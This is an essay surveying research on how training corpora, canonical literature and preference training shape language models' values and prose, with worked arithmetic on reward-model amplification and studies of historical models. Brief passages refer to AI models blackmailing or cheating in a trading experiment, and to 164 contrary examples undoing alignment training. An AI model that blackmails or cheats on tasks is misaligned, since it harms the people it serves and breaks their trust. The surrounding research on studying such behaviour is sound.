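Claude's constitution has more in common with scripture than with a literary canon. A single institution issues it, and models train on far more commentary than on the text itself. The invented charter's rules, for example, fit on one page, yet some of the models trained on a billion tokens about them. Human commentators on scripture argue with one another, sometimes for centuries, but Anthropic generates its documents with models prompted to agree with the constitution, so the documents repeat its view in thousands of forms without disputing it.

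The works in a literary canon do not agree in this way. Homer's heroes kill for glory, Machiavelli advises princes to break their word when it suits them, and Tolstoy came to think that most of what society calls success is worthless. Arnold valued this disagreement because it showed him the limits of modern authorities such as Franklin. For a company that wants its model never to blackmail anybody, it is mainly a drawback. A model that has read the whole canon has an example for almost any course of action, and its later training will determine which it follows. Judging by the clerks in the trading experiment, this training would not need to be very strong.

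If reasons matter as much as Kutasov and colleagues found, books that explain their characters' conduct should pass on values better than books that don't. George Eliot's narrator regularly stops to explain why a character has deceived himself, while Hemingway leaves the reader to work it out. A model would then learn more about conduct from *Middlemarch* than from *The Sun Also Rises*, and perhaps more from a plain moral tract than from either. This ranking has nothing to do with literary merit, which is consistent with Bloom's denial that the canon makes anyone better.

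It may also matter whom a story is about. The exemplary documents describe AIs, and a model has to play an AI. Nothing in *Middlemarch* suggests that an assistant should act like Dorothea Brooke. But the advice experiment gives some reason to hope that texts about people can also pass on values. The people in those conversations had human problems with colleagues and rules, and training on them still improved what Claude did when Claude itself was under threat.

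### Models brought up on old print

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a certain date. Nobody wrote this text to teach a model anything, so it should pass on whatever its writers took for granted. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments, so canonical works are only part of it. Levine and colleagues compared the model with a twin trained on modern web pages, but only on language, arithmetic and knowledge. On attitudes, they only warn that Talkie reflects the values of its texts and may offend people.

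Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, measured some attitudes in the answers of a model called Talkie. They turned twelve questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support her, and had the model complete each with a verdict and a reason. They sampled every answer 25 times and, as a rule, used the most common verdict. Talkie's verdicts were that the death penalty for murder is justifiable, that spanking a child who misbehaves is too, "because it prevents him from doing worse", and that marriages between people of different races will fail. On ten of the twelve questions, its verdict was the opposite of that given by GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model.

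That figure exaggerates the difference between the two periods, because the team deliberately picked contested moral questions, including some on which opinion had changed greatly. GPT-5.5 is also a far more capable model with different post-training, and it often avoided taking a side until the researchers made it choose. Talkie's modern twin would be a fairer comparison, and Yakura and colleagues recommend using it.

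It is harder to say whether Talkie's answers match what people thought in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them, compared with an average of four for coin tosses. The polls are also later than the model's training texts, in some cases by more than thirty years, so opinion may have changed in between. Yakura and colleagues regard the model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries kept, and warn against treating it as a sample of the public, since many people left no writing behind.

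The study mainly tested how such a model affects people today. The researchers assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Beforehand, both groups believed that people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. On a seven-point scale, the average gap in the Talkie group went from 0.80 points in favour of the past to 0.07 in favour of the present. The gap hardly changed in the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie therefore dislodged a stock notion, much as Arnold hoped old books would, by being disagreeable. The Talkie group was no more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to report reconsidering their own values.

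*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model somewhat smaller than Talkie and trained on text from before the First World War. Nearly 98 per cent of that text comes from Harvard library books released by the Institutional Data Initiative. Levine and colleagues had used Claude to judge Talkie's answers during post-training, and concede that this gave it some modern habits; an earlier version of Talkie had started answering in lists. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues made their model's example answers almost entirely out of words in the historical passages they came from. They tested the model's general ability and its knowledge of events after 1913. They did not measure its moral attitudes, so nobody can yet say whether these are more or less severe than Talkie's.

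Other work on historical models doesn't fill the gap. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 866 questions to test how well models can answer as a particular kind of writer would have between 1831 and 1930. Talkie was the best of the openly available models at recognising authentic answers, but commercial models were better at writing plausible ones. The test measures fidelity to a period, so a model could score well by imitating opinions it never otherwise expresses. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish print from before 1918. Of the scanned documents in that corpus, 94 per cent are issues of periodicals, and four fifths of the text comes from a single library in Kraków.

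Historical models therefore offer some evidence that a corpus passes on attitudes even when nobody chose it for that purpose, though none about great books in particular. Talkie's training data presumably included John Stuart Mill on the subjection of women, but it also included thousands of newspapers whose editors disagreed with him.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained one model on canonical literature and another on matched ordinary text, then compared their values. In the closest study, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model extract moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. They kept the 156 dilemmas in which a logic program confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model from Google's Gemma 4 family argued each dilemma from five ethical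 positions, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. It then judged its own arguments in pairs, and further training made the winning kind more probable. Another copy of the model did the same with invented dilemmas.

Training a model on novels rather than invented dilemmas made very little difference. Both copies learned to give firm verdicts full of "must" and "should". After training on the novels, the model changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3. The copy trained on invented dilemmas improved nearly as much. The novels did not improve the model's judgement, though. It picked the right moral for a fable 53.4 per cent of the time, down from 56.5, and accepted a user's slanted account of a problem more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues credit the novels only with making answers somewhat more direct.

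This is weak evidence against literature, because the study didn't give the model the novels themselves. It presented a dilemma from *Les Misérables* as a brief premise and two competing duties, without the thousand-odd pages in which Victor Hugo makes the choice feel hard. The study also ran each version only once.

*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) comes closer because it tests the effect of novels. It compares two models of an older type that fills in missing words, one trained with novels in its corpus and one without. The novels improved predictions about people and how they persist through a text. But the study measured word prediction, not values, and the novels came from Smashwords, a site for self-published books. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, suggest the right kind of design. They write that researchers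 could train models with and without the New Woman novels of the 1890s and compare the results to learn whether those novels changed attitudes to marriage. They only suggested this experiment, and studied period style instead.

To run such an experiment on the canon, researchers would need two sets of books that differ in reputation and as little else as possible. One set could be Bloom's three thousand titles, and the other could contain a comparable forgotten book for each. Libraries such as Harvard's could supply the forgotten books to match the older titles. Four passes through either set would be 1.6 billion tokens, less than a third of the text about AI that Tice and colleagues added to each of their models.

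The starting model is a harder problem. Any ordinary model has already been trained on countless summaries of *Hamlet* and opinions about it, so the researchers would have to pretrain a new one on a corpus without either set of books and with as little literary criticism as possible. It would have to be fairly large, because Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a model with four billion parameters, whatever the dose. Each of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and a convincing study would need several runs for each set of books.

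Two more sets would help explain any difference. One could consist of moral essays by writers such as Montaigne and Samuel Johnson, who argue openly about conduct. The other could be machine-written commentary on the canonical novels. If the commentary did as much good as the novels, a developer would not need to buy the novels. If the canonical and forgotten novels did equally well, and both did better than web pages, the benefit would come from fiction or good editing rather than reputation.

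Once the models have had identical post-training, the researchers should watch what they do in long tasks that offer a chance to cheat. People from several countries could judge each model's advice on hard cases without knowing which model gave it. The researchers could also measure how often each model questions a user's false premise, since that is the habit Arnold most wanted reading to produce. They should repeat these tests after giving the models a small number of contrary examples, because 164 such examples were enough to undo what 190 million tokens had taught the trading clerk.

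## Preference data and the narrowing of taste

Each of the 164 contrary examples that changed the trading clerk's conduct showed the model one right answer, whereas preference data contains only judges' votes for one of two answers. A developer turns thousands of these votes into a score and trains a language model to raise it. The usual method can lead the model to write almost exclusively what a modest majority of the judges preferred.

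### How 60 per cent becomes 98

Developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a number *r*, its reward, and assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If 60 per cent of judges prefer style A to style B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Developers train a reward model to predict these rewards from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has voted on.

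Further training then makes the language model produce answers with higher rewards. If reward were all that counted, the model would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer only exploited a fault in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the standard solution. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

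(old probability) × exp(*r*/β).

Suppose the model used styles A and B equally often before this training. With β at 1, it ends up using them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, matching the votes. With β at 0.5, the split is 69 to 31. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model uses style A 98 per cent of the time. Even if it had used style A only a tenth of the time at first, at this setting it would end up using it more than 86 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, but it moves the model in this direction.

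If a developer must give everyone the same service and knows nothing about them, always choosing the majority's style is the best policy. Always using style A gives 60 per cent of readers the style they like better, while picking a style at random in proportion to the votes does so for only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4).

Whether losing style B harms readers depends on how strongly each judge prefers one style, which may not be clear from the votes. If every judge is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten, readers lose very little. If six judges in ten always want A and the other four always want B, four readers in ten will almost never get the style they prefer. The formula gives a gap of 0.41 in both cases.

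### Expert readers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how two groups judged the same prose. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages from each author. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own passages.

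In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors and trained GPT-4o further on one author at a time. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage over the human one. The percentages follow from the published odds ratios, which look more extreme because each is the square of the ordinary odds.

| AI passage and question | Expert readers | General readers |
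|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's works: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author's works: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

The top row shows how much the result depends on who votes. If a developer used the general readers' votes on quality, with β at 0.1 and the two kinds of prose equally common at the start, AI prose would make up 95 per cent of the output. With the experts' votes, it would make up less than one part in 20,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a larger poll, a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared AI and human passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. Under the same formula, that 54 per cent preference would give AI prose 83 per cent of the output.

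Hume would have trusted the experts, who have had more practice and made more comparisons. The experts also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.41 on the quality of the first set of passages, while the general readers scored 0.08. The general readers' 57 per cent therefore hardly describes a shared taste, since it averages the judgments of people who agreed little more than they would have by chance. Training would still turn that average into a firm house style.

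The experts came from similar programmes, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same rules there. They also chose a passage less often when detection software rated it as more obviously AI-written, so some may have recognised it as AI writing and marked it down for that. Clichés explained about a sixth of this effect.

Training on a single author removed most of the signs of AI writing. The software flagged 97 per cent of the passages produced from instructions alone but only 3 per cent of those from the retrained models, and expert readers now preferred the AI passages. The median cost was $81 per author. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a prose style from exemplary texts even after post-training, and that the flat style of ordinary AI prose is a default rather than a limit on ability. It is weaker evidence that the models write as well as novelists, because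 the human competitors were also imitating someone else to order, and neither they nor the models had to sustain a story past 450 words.

### A taste for the familiar

Judges also seem to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a systematic preference for it in existing preference data, as psychologists would expect, and called this typicality bias. The probability that a model gives a text before any post-training is a rough measure of the text's familiarity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), judges tend to choose the more probable answer even when both are equally correct.

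This bias makes a model favour its likeliest answers even more. Suppose judges think three answers are equally good, and the original model gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The judges add a small bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of each answer's original probability *p*. With that bonus, the formula for the new model makes each answer's share proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and the difference in familiarity alone changes the shares to 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

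Canonical novels are harder for language models to predict than other novels, so a bias toward predictable text works against prose of that kind. A reward model trained on votes with this bias would probably score a page of *Middlemarch* lower than a smoother modern paraphrase.

Preference data is only one cause of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews the research on where it begins. In one study, Liu found that a model's answers stayed varied after it had trained on example replies and narrowed when it trained on preferences. The finished models gave only one answer, in different words, to between 40 and 79 per cent of a set of factual questions, though that may be a good thing for questions of fact. But Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so in that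 case the model was copying its example texts too closely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that the largest loss of variety comes at different stages in different model families, and that some models are more varied than the human writing they are meant to match.

Some narrowing has nothing to do with taste. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time, although they could describe an even distribution correctly. In some cases the favoured option's raw score was more than 14 units above the next, which makes it over a million times as probable.

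That gap between what a model can describe and what it does suggests an easy remedy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The Decoder reports that this made creative writing between 1.6 and 2.1 times as varied. When asked for a joke about cars, a model always said that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. When asked for five jokes with probabilities, it produced five different ones, including one about a Jedi who drives a Toy-Yoda. The probabilities may not be needed, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers together worked about as well. Either way, the model could still produce the other jokes after post-training, but most users never see them because they ask for only one.

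Familiarity also can't fully explain how the newest models write. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and other constructions that readers take longer to process. One possible explanation is that raters favour text that seems polished at a glance, and training then exaggerates its features beyond what people would write themselves.

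### The river of time

If companies all collect votes from similar people, their models should become more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies on different continents, both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

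A request for a metaphor about time became the best-known example, because so many models answered that time is a river. In their reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, compared with 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the original models. There was also a long tail of rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

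Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the measurement. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a rough length, so they will look similar whatever they say. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The corresponding figure in *Artificial Hivemind* was 61 per cent. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request.

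Neither group compared the models with people. Heraclitus compared the world to a river 2,500 years ago, and most human writers might well choose the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online but left them out of the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

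Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each answer, where most datasets use a handful, and found that the judges often disagreed. Reward models matched the average human rating less well on answers that divided people, and on answers that people thought about equally good. Training can greatly amplify small errors in these scores. Suppose people like two poems equally, but a reward model scores one 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, training would turn a 50–50 split between the two kinds of poem into 88 to 12.

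### Votes from many countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that collecting votes from a wider range of people is not enough, because voters can only choose among the answers they are shown. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, had already widened the range of voters to include people born in 75 countries.

The team, mostly from Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the replies to reflect different values, such as religious tradition, a secular outlook and a balance between them. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies were secular and stressed self-expression over security.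 By the team's measure, the models' replies covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

One of their examples is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that speaks of their faith, and others would not. If a dataset offers four secular replies, a religious voter will still pick one, perhaps the warmest, and the developer learns nothing about the reply she wanted. The team used PRISM's answers to test four common methods of training or instructing a model to favour traditional values. They had difficulty with all four, even though the answers came from 21 different models.

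The team then told a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one reply that stressed security rose from 30 to 53 per cent. All four methods now did much better. One model prompted this way gave more useful choices than 21 models answering independently. The team used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries.

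Datasets from many countries can therefore widen what a model is able to learn, provided the answers on offer differ, but it is less certain that they widen what it says. These experiments trained or instructed a model towards one set of values at a time, which would suit a developer who wants a separate model for each community. If the developer pools everybody's votes into one reward, the formula will still favour the majority's answer, however many countries voted. Another possible remedy, which doesn't involve votes, is to have a model think in a mixture of languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gives the model's answers broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values.

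### Ten rounds of choosing

The text and pictures that people keep from one model often end up in the training data of the next. Ferbach and colleagues give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset includes only the enlarged pictures. Developers make a similar selection when they build a corpus using quality filters that imitate an earlier model's ratings.

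Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to several candidates. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies every style's share by exp(*r*), where *r* is that style's reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a model starts with 50 per cent plain prose (reward 1.2), 30 per cent ornate prose (reward 1.0) and 20 per cent dialect (reward 0.8).

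| Stage | Plain | Ornate | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After 1 round | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| After 5 rounds | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| After 10 rounds | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| After 20 rounds | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Long run, with half human text in every round | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Long run, with a tenth human text in every round | 82% | 13% | 5% |

After *t* rounds, the result is the same as one course of preference training with β at 1/*t*. Ten rounds of people keeping what they like therefore have the same effect as one course with β at 0.1, even if no developer planned it. The drift is slower when users choose among only a few candidates.

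Ferbach and colleagues prove that without human text the process ends with only the highest-reward answers the first model could already produce, so it cannot discover anything better. A literary canon can add writers like Melville or Hurston decades late because their books are still in the library, but this process cannot add a style that was missing from the first model.

The last two rows of the table assume that developers add human text in every round, and that this text keeps its original mixture of styles. The added text pulls the shares back towards 50, 30 and 20, and they settle where this pull balances the effect of users' choices. In this arithmetic, even a one-tenth share of human text keeps dialect from disappearing, but the proven guarantee is narrower. With four candidates per choice, it covers only mixtures in which less than a quarter of the training data is selected machine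 output.

Ferbach and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with small photographs. They repeatedly retrained an image model on pictures that a classifier preferred. When the classifier rewarded pictures of aeroplanes, the model ended up drawing almost nothing else. They then rewarded pictures the classifier could identify confidently, whatever the subject. Some subjects were easier to identify than others, and the mixture still became more and more uneven. Adding real photographs in each round kept it roughly even. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) later found that a limited amount of real data was not enough when someone deliberately made misleading choices.

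The human text is the weak point in this defence. If people learn to write from AI assistants, or let the assistants write for them, the text that developers add as "human" will drift towards plain prose too. Books printed before language models existed won't change, so a library like Harvard's would be a stable source of human text, though mostly from the nineteenth century.

### Collapse without a judge

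This narrowing is different from *model collapse*, the decay of models that train on other models' output, though people often confuse the two. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that model collapse can happen without anyone choosing among the outputs. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one text out of a hundred. If the next model trains on 100 of its texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the phrase, and the next model may then never use it. Over many generations, such accidents remove the rare things first and finally leave a model that produces nearly the same output every time.

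Collapse loses rare material by chance and makes the output worse, so someone is likely to notice. But the average rating goes up as selection removes whatever the judges like a little less, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady improvement.

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that they assumed each generation's data replaces the last. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the argument. In theory, collapse is inevitable for a model of any size if developers discard the human data and train only on the newest machine output, but Kazdan and colleagues showed in 2025 that training remains stable if developers keep the old data and add the new to it. The paper also mentions a concern that collapse may come earlier and be more severe for languages with little text.

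These replies largely refute the prediction that model collapse will affect big companies working in English, since those companies have no reason to discard the human text they already own. The replies are much weaker against the concern about selection. In the example with half human text, the shares are stable at 56, 28 and 16 per cent, but dialect has permanently lost a fifth of its original share.

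### When nothing else is left

In *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, the writer Afra Wang (2026) compares the training of language models to the Chinese internet, which, in the words of the essay's subtitle, "ran on reward and punishment". She calls the usual AI style, with its frequent use of "tapestry" and "delve", a "low-effort, overfitted register". She reads Joan Didion to follow a mind working on its own chaos, and feels cheated when such a voice turns out to have no person behind it. In *We Are All Wall Dancers Now*, an interview with Yi-Ling Liu, Wang endorses the idea that everyone inside China's system of internet controls keeps asking "How should I move?" Even Hu Xijin, a former editor of a nationalist newspaper, was temporarily banned in 2024.

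The comparison is fair about the result, because writers and models both stop producing what isn't rewarded once they have learned what gets rewarded and what gets punished. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) shows that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to agree with the state, so censorship of writers can also narrow what models produce.

The comparison with censorship is weaker when it comes to causes. A censor forbids particular opinions and can ruin a person who expresses them, while a rater who prefers numbered points to a story isn't trying to suppress stories. People who are punished for what they say also still want to say it. Chinese internet users, for example, answered the official campaign for a "harmonious" society with jokes about river crabs, because the Mandarin words for "harmonious" and "river crab" sound alike. Preference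 training gives a model no comparable reason to work around its raters, so in this respect mild, well-meant votes could leave less variety than censorship does.

After twenty rounds of selection, the judges' preferences are the same as they were at the start, but plain prose now makes up 99 per cent of the output. That share hardly changes from one round to the next, so plain prose resembles the lasting standard Arnold wanted. The gap between plain prose and dialect is still 0.4, which means about 40 per cent of judges would choose the dialect if they saw the two side by side. Dialect has almost vanished, to a hundredth of a per cent of the output, because of the selection procedure. Wrong answers to 17 times 24 are also rare in a good model's output, but they would lose nearly every vote among people who can multiply.

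This suggests a way to test whether a standard is sound or survives only because judges no longer see alternatives. A developer could have good writers produce new examples of styles its models have almost stopped using, then ask judges to compare them with the house style. If judges strongly prefer the house style, the standard has some merit, but if the other styles do nearly as well, it is stable only for lack of alternatives.

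The judges need to have formed their taste on other texts. Otherwise the test is open to Barbara Herrnstein Smith's objection that people learn how to judge works from famous works. Readers who know only censored newspapers may be satisfied with a model that writes like those newspapers, while Chinese readers in Taipei or Vancouver could say what was missing. For AI prose, suitable judges are still easy to find among people who read a great deal before 2022. In thirty years a developer may have to look for readers who have mostly avoided AI writing, and those readers will probably be unusual in other ways too.

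## What models treat as authoritative

A model can treat something as authoritative by naming some works before others, by following one source when sources conflict, or by writing in a particular style by default. For example, a model asked for a good novel might name *Pride and Prejudice*. If asked where Jane Austen wrote it, the model might search the web, find a newspaper and a blog that disagree, and repeat the newspaper's version. It might also write "honor" rather than "honour." These habits may have different causes. Experiments show that developers' choice of training data can produce some of them, but for others the link is still a guess.

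### The books that come first

Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, asked four models for lists of books. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Llama, all now old. The researchers varied the number of titles they requested and the wording, asking for books, fiction, classics, the literary canon, or a "Western" or "global" canon. They collected 30,302 pairs of title and author.

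All four models named *Pride and Prejudice* most often, with 652 mentions in total. *The Great Gatsby*, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *1984* came next, and the top ten also included *Don Quixote*, the *Odyssey* and *The Catcher in the Rye*. Those ten books make up less than half a per cent of the 2,238 titles named but about 14 per cent of the mentions. Half of all titles appeared no more than twice. Several of the top ten are commonly taught in American high schools, which fits Guillory's view that schools matter more to a canon than critics do.

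When the prompt asked for a global canon, only 15 per cent of the authors came from outside the West. Including authors with one Western and one non-Western nationality raises the figure to 20 per cent. By the same count, a request for "the literary canon" gave 14 per cent, so asking for a global canon raised the non-Western share by about six percentage points.

It is hard to say what share would be fair. Americans made up 52 per cent of the authors, the same as their share of the world's book registrations. The British made up 20 per cent of the authors but only 3 per cent of registrations. Women made up 41 per cent of the authors, far more than in Bloom's canon. All the prompts were in English and all the models came from American companies, so a Chinese model prompted in Chinese might well produce a different list.

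Toro Isaza and Kopp suspect the cause is English training text that repeatedly discusses the same few authors. They couldn't check, because most companies don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute does, and Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used its Olmo 3 models to test a similar idea in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, products and works of art appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text, then asked the models which of two items was more popular. For works of art, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the counts.

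That figure overstates the effect of frequency, because the team compared the 200 rarest works in its sample with the 200 most common. Among the 200 most common, where a canon would be found, the correlation was 0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in rank. Another limitation is that the team asked which work was more popular, and a model ought to answer that by picking the better-known one. Frequency clearly separates famous works from obscure ones, but this study gives much weaker evidence that it determines the order among the famous.

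Frequency may also explain why the word "global" had so little effect. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked an earlier OLMo model about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model favoured items that were extremely common in its training data, whichever culture the prompt named.

The link between a work's frequency and a model's answers is well supported, but the claim that developers created the ranking by filtering or repeating texts is an inference. Two centuries of readers, teachers and film-makers have filled the web with writing about *Pride and Prejudice*, so the favourite would appear often even in a corpus that kept every page.

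### Books that survive and books that dissolve

Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar and former humanities dean, would deny that such a list is a canon. In *The New Canon Wars*, she argues that AI systems process all writing as "an undifferentiated sea of language patterns", without recognising distinct texts or tracing their influence on one another. She thinks influence makes a canon. In her view, the *Odyssey* is a great book because of the people who read it, translated it and responded to it, and a student learns this by tracing that influence.

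Every training text adjusts the same set of parameters, and no part of the model is reserved for canonical works. But models can still memorise some books almost in full. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from the pirated collection Books3. At every tenth character of each book, they gave a model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This test is stricter than it sounds, because to pass, a model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87 per cent.

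Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it reproduced almost all of the latter when given the opening words. All 200 books were in the same collection, so a developer's decision to include that collection can't explain why the model memorised some and not others. Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons for memorisation are not fully understood. The obvious possible cause is extra copies and quotations elsewhere on the web.

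In 2023 Kent Chang and colleagues removed a character's name from passages of fiction and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 did best on out-of-copyright classics and on science fiction and fantasy. It did worst on books by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. The more often a book's passages appeared on the web, the better the model knew the book, so fans as well as professors can apparently make a novel familiar to a model.

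A model can also recognise a book without having memorised its wording. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, showed models short passages from 20 well-known novels. On average, the models named the right title and author for 64 per cent of the English passages. The team then machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, for which they had found no published translations of the novels. GPT-4o still identified 69 per cent of these passages, but when a character's name was removed, it supplied the right name only 6 per cent of the time.

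This ability varies widely by novelist. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) asked a small Llama model who wrote single sentences from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. The model was right a third of the time overall, but 88 per cent of the time for Charles Dickens and 1.3 per cent for Marie Corelli, one of the best-selling novelists of the 1890s. Some of the Dickens score may be guesswork, since a model that answered "Dickens" to any Victorian sentence would score very well on Dickens.

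Corelli's prose was distinctive enough to recognise, but the original model had not connected it with her name. After the researchers trained the model on labelled sentences from every author, it identified her 62 per cent of the time, while its score for Dickens fell to 44 per cent.

Robbins is therefore wrong about the most famous books but roughly right about the others. A few works stay distinct while thousands of others leave little more than a general sense of how novels go, so the result is more like a canon surrounded by an archive than a sea.

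Robbins's point about influence is stronger. She grants that a model can recite who borrowed from Homer, because scholars have written it down, but she doubts that it can trace such borrowings on its own. Tests in which a model names the author of a sentence don't measure this ability. In a better test, a model would have to find borrowings that scholars discovered after its training ended, using only the two texts. Robbins formed her view while using GPT-3 in 2020 and wrote only that AI can't do this "yet", so current models might be able to.

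### How a name earns trust

A model can learn to rely on a source without being told that the source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with invented data in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave historical people nonsense names, such as *xyz* for Cleopatra. The training text contained definitions linking these names to the people, along with questions and answers such as what *xyz* did for a living (queen).

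Every definition began with one of two random strings of letters, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new nonsense names, using the same two strings but no questions. When they tested it afterwards, the model had learned more from the definitions with the reliable string, answering more questions correctly about the people they described.

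One possible explanation is that, after the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable string tended to change the model's parameters in the same direction as learning the matching answers. The researchers measured this alignment and found it weaker for the unreliable string, but they don't regard the question as settled.

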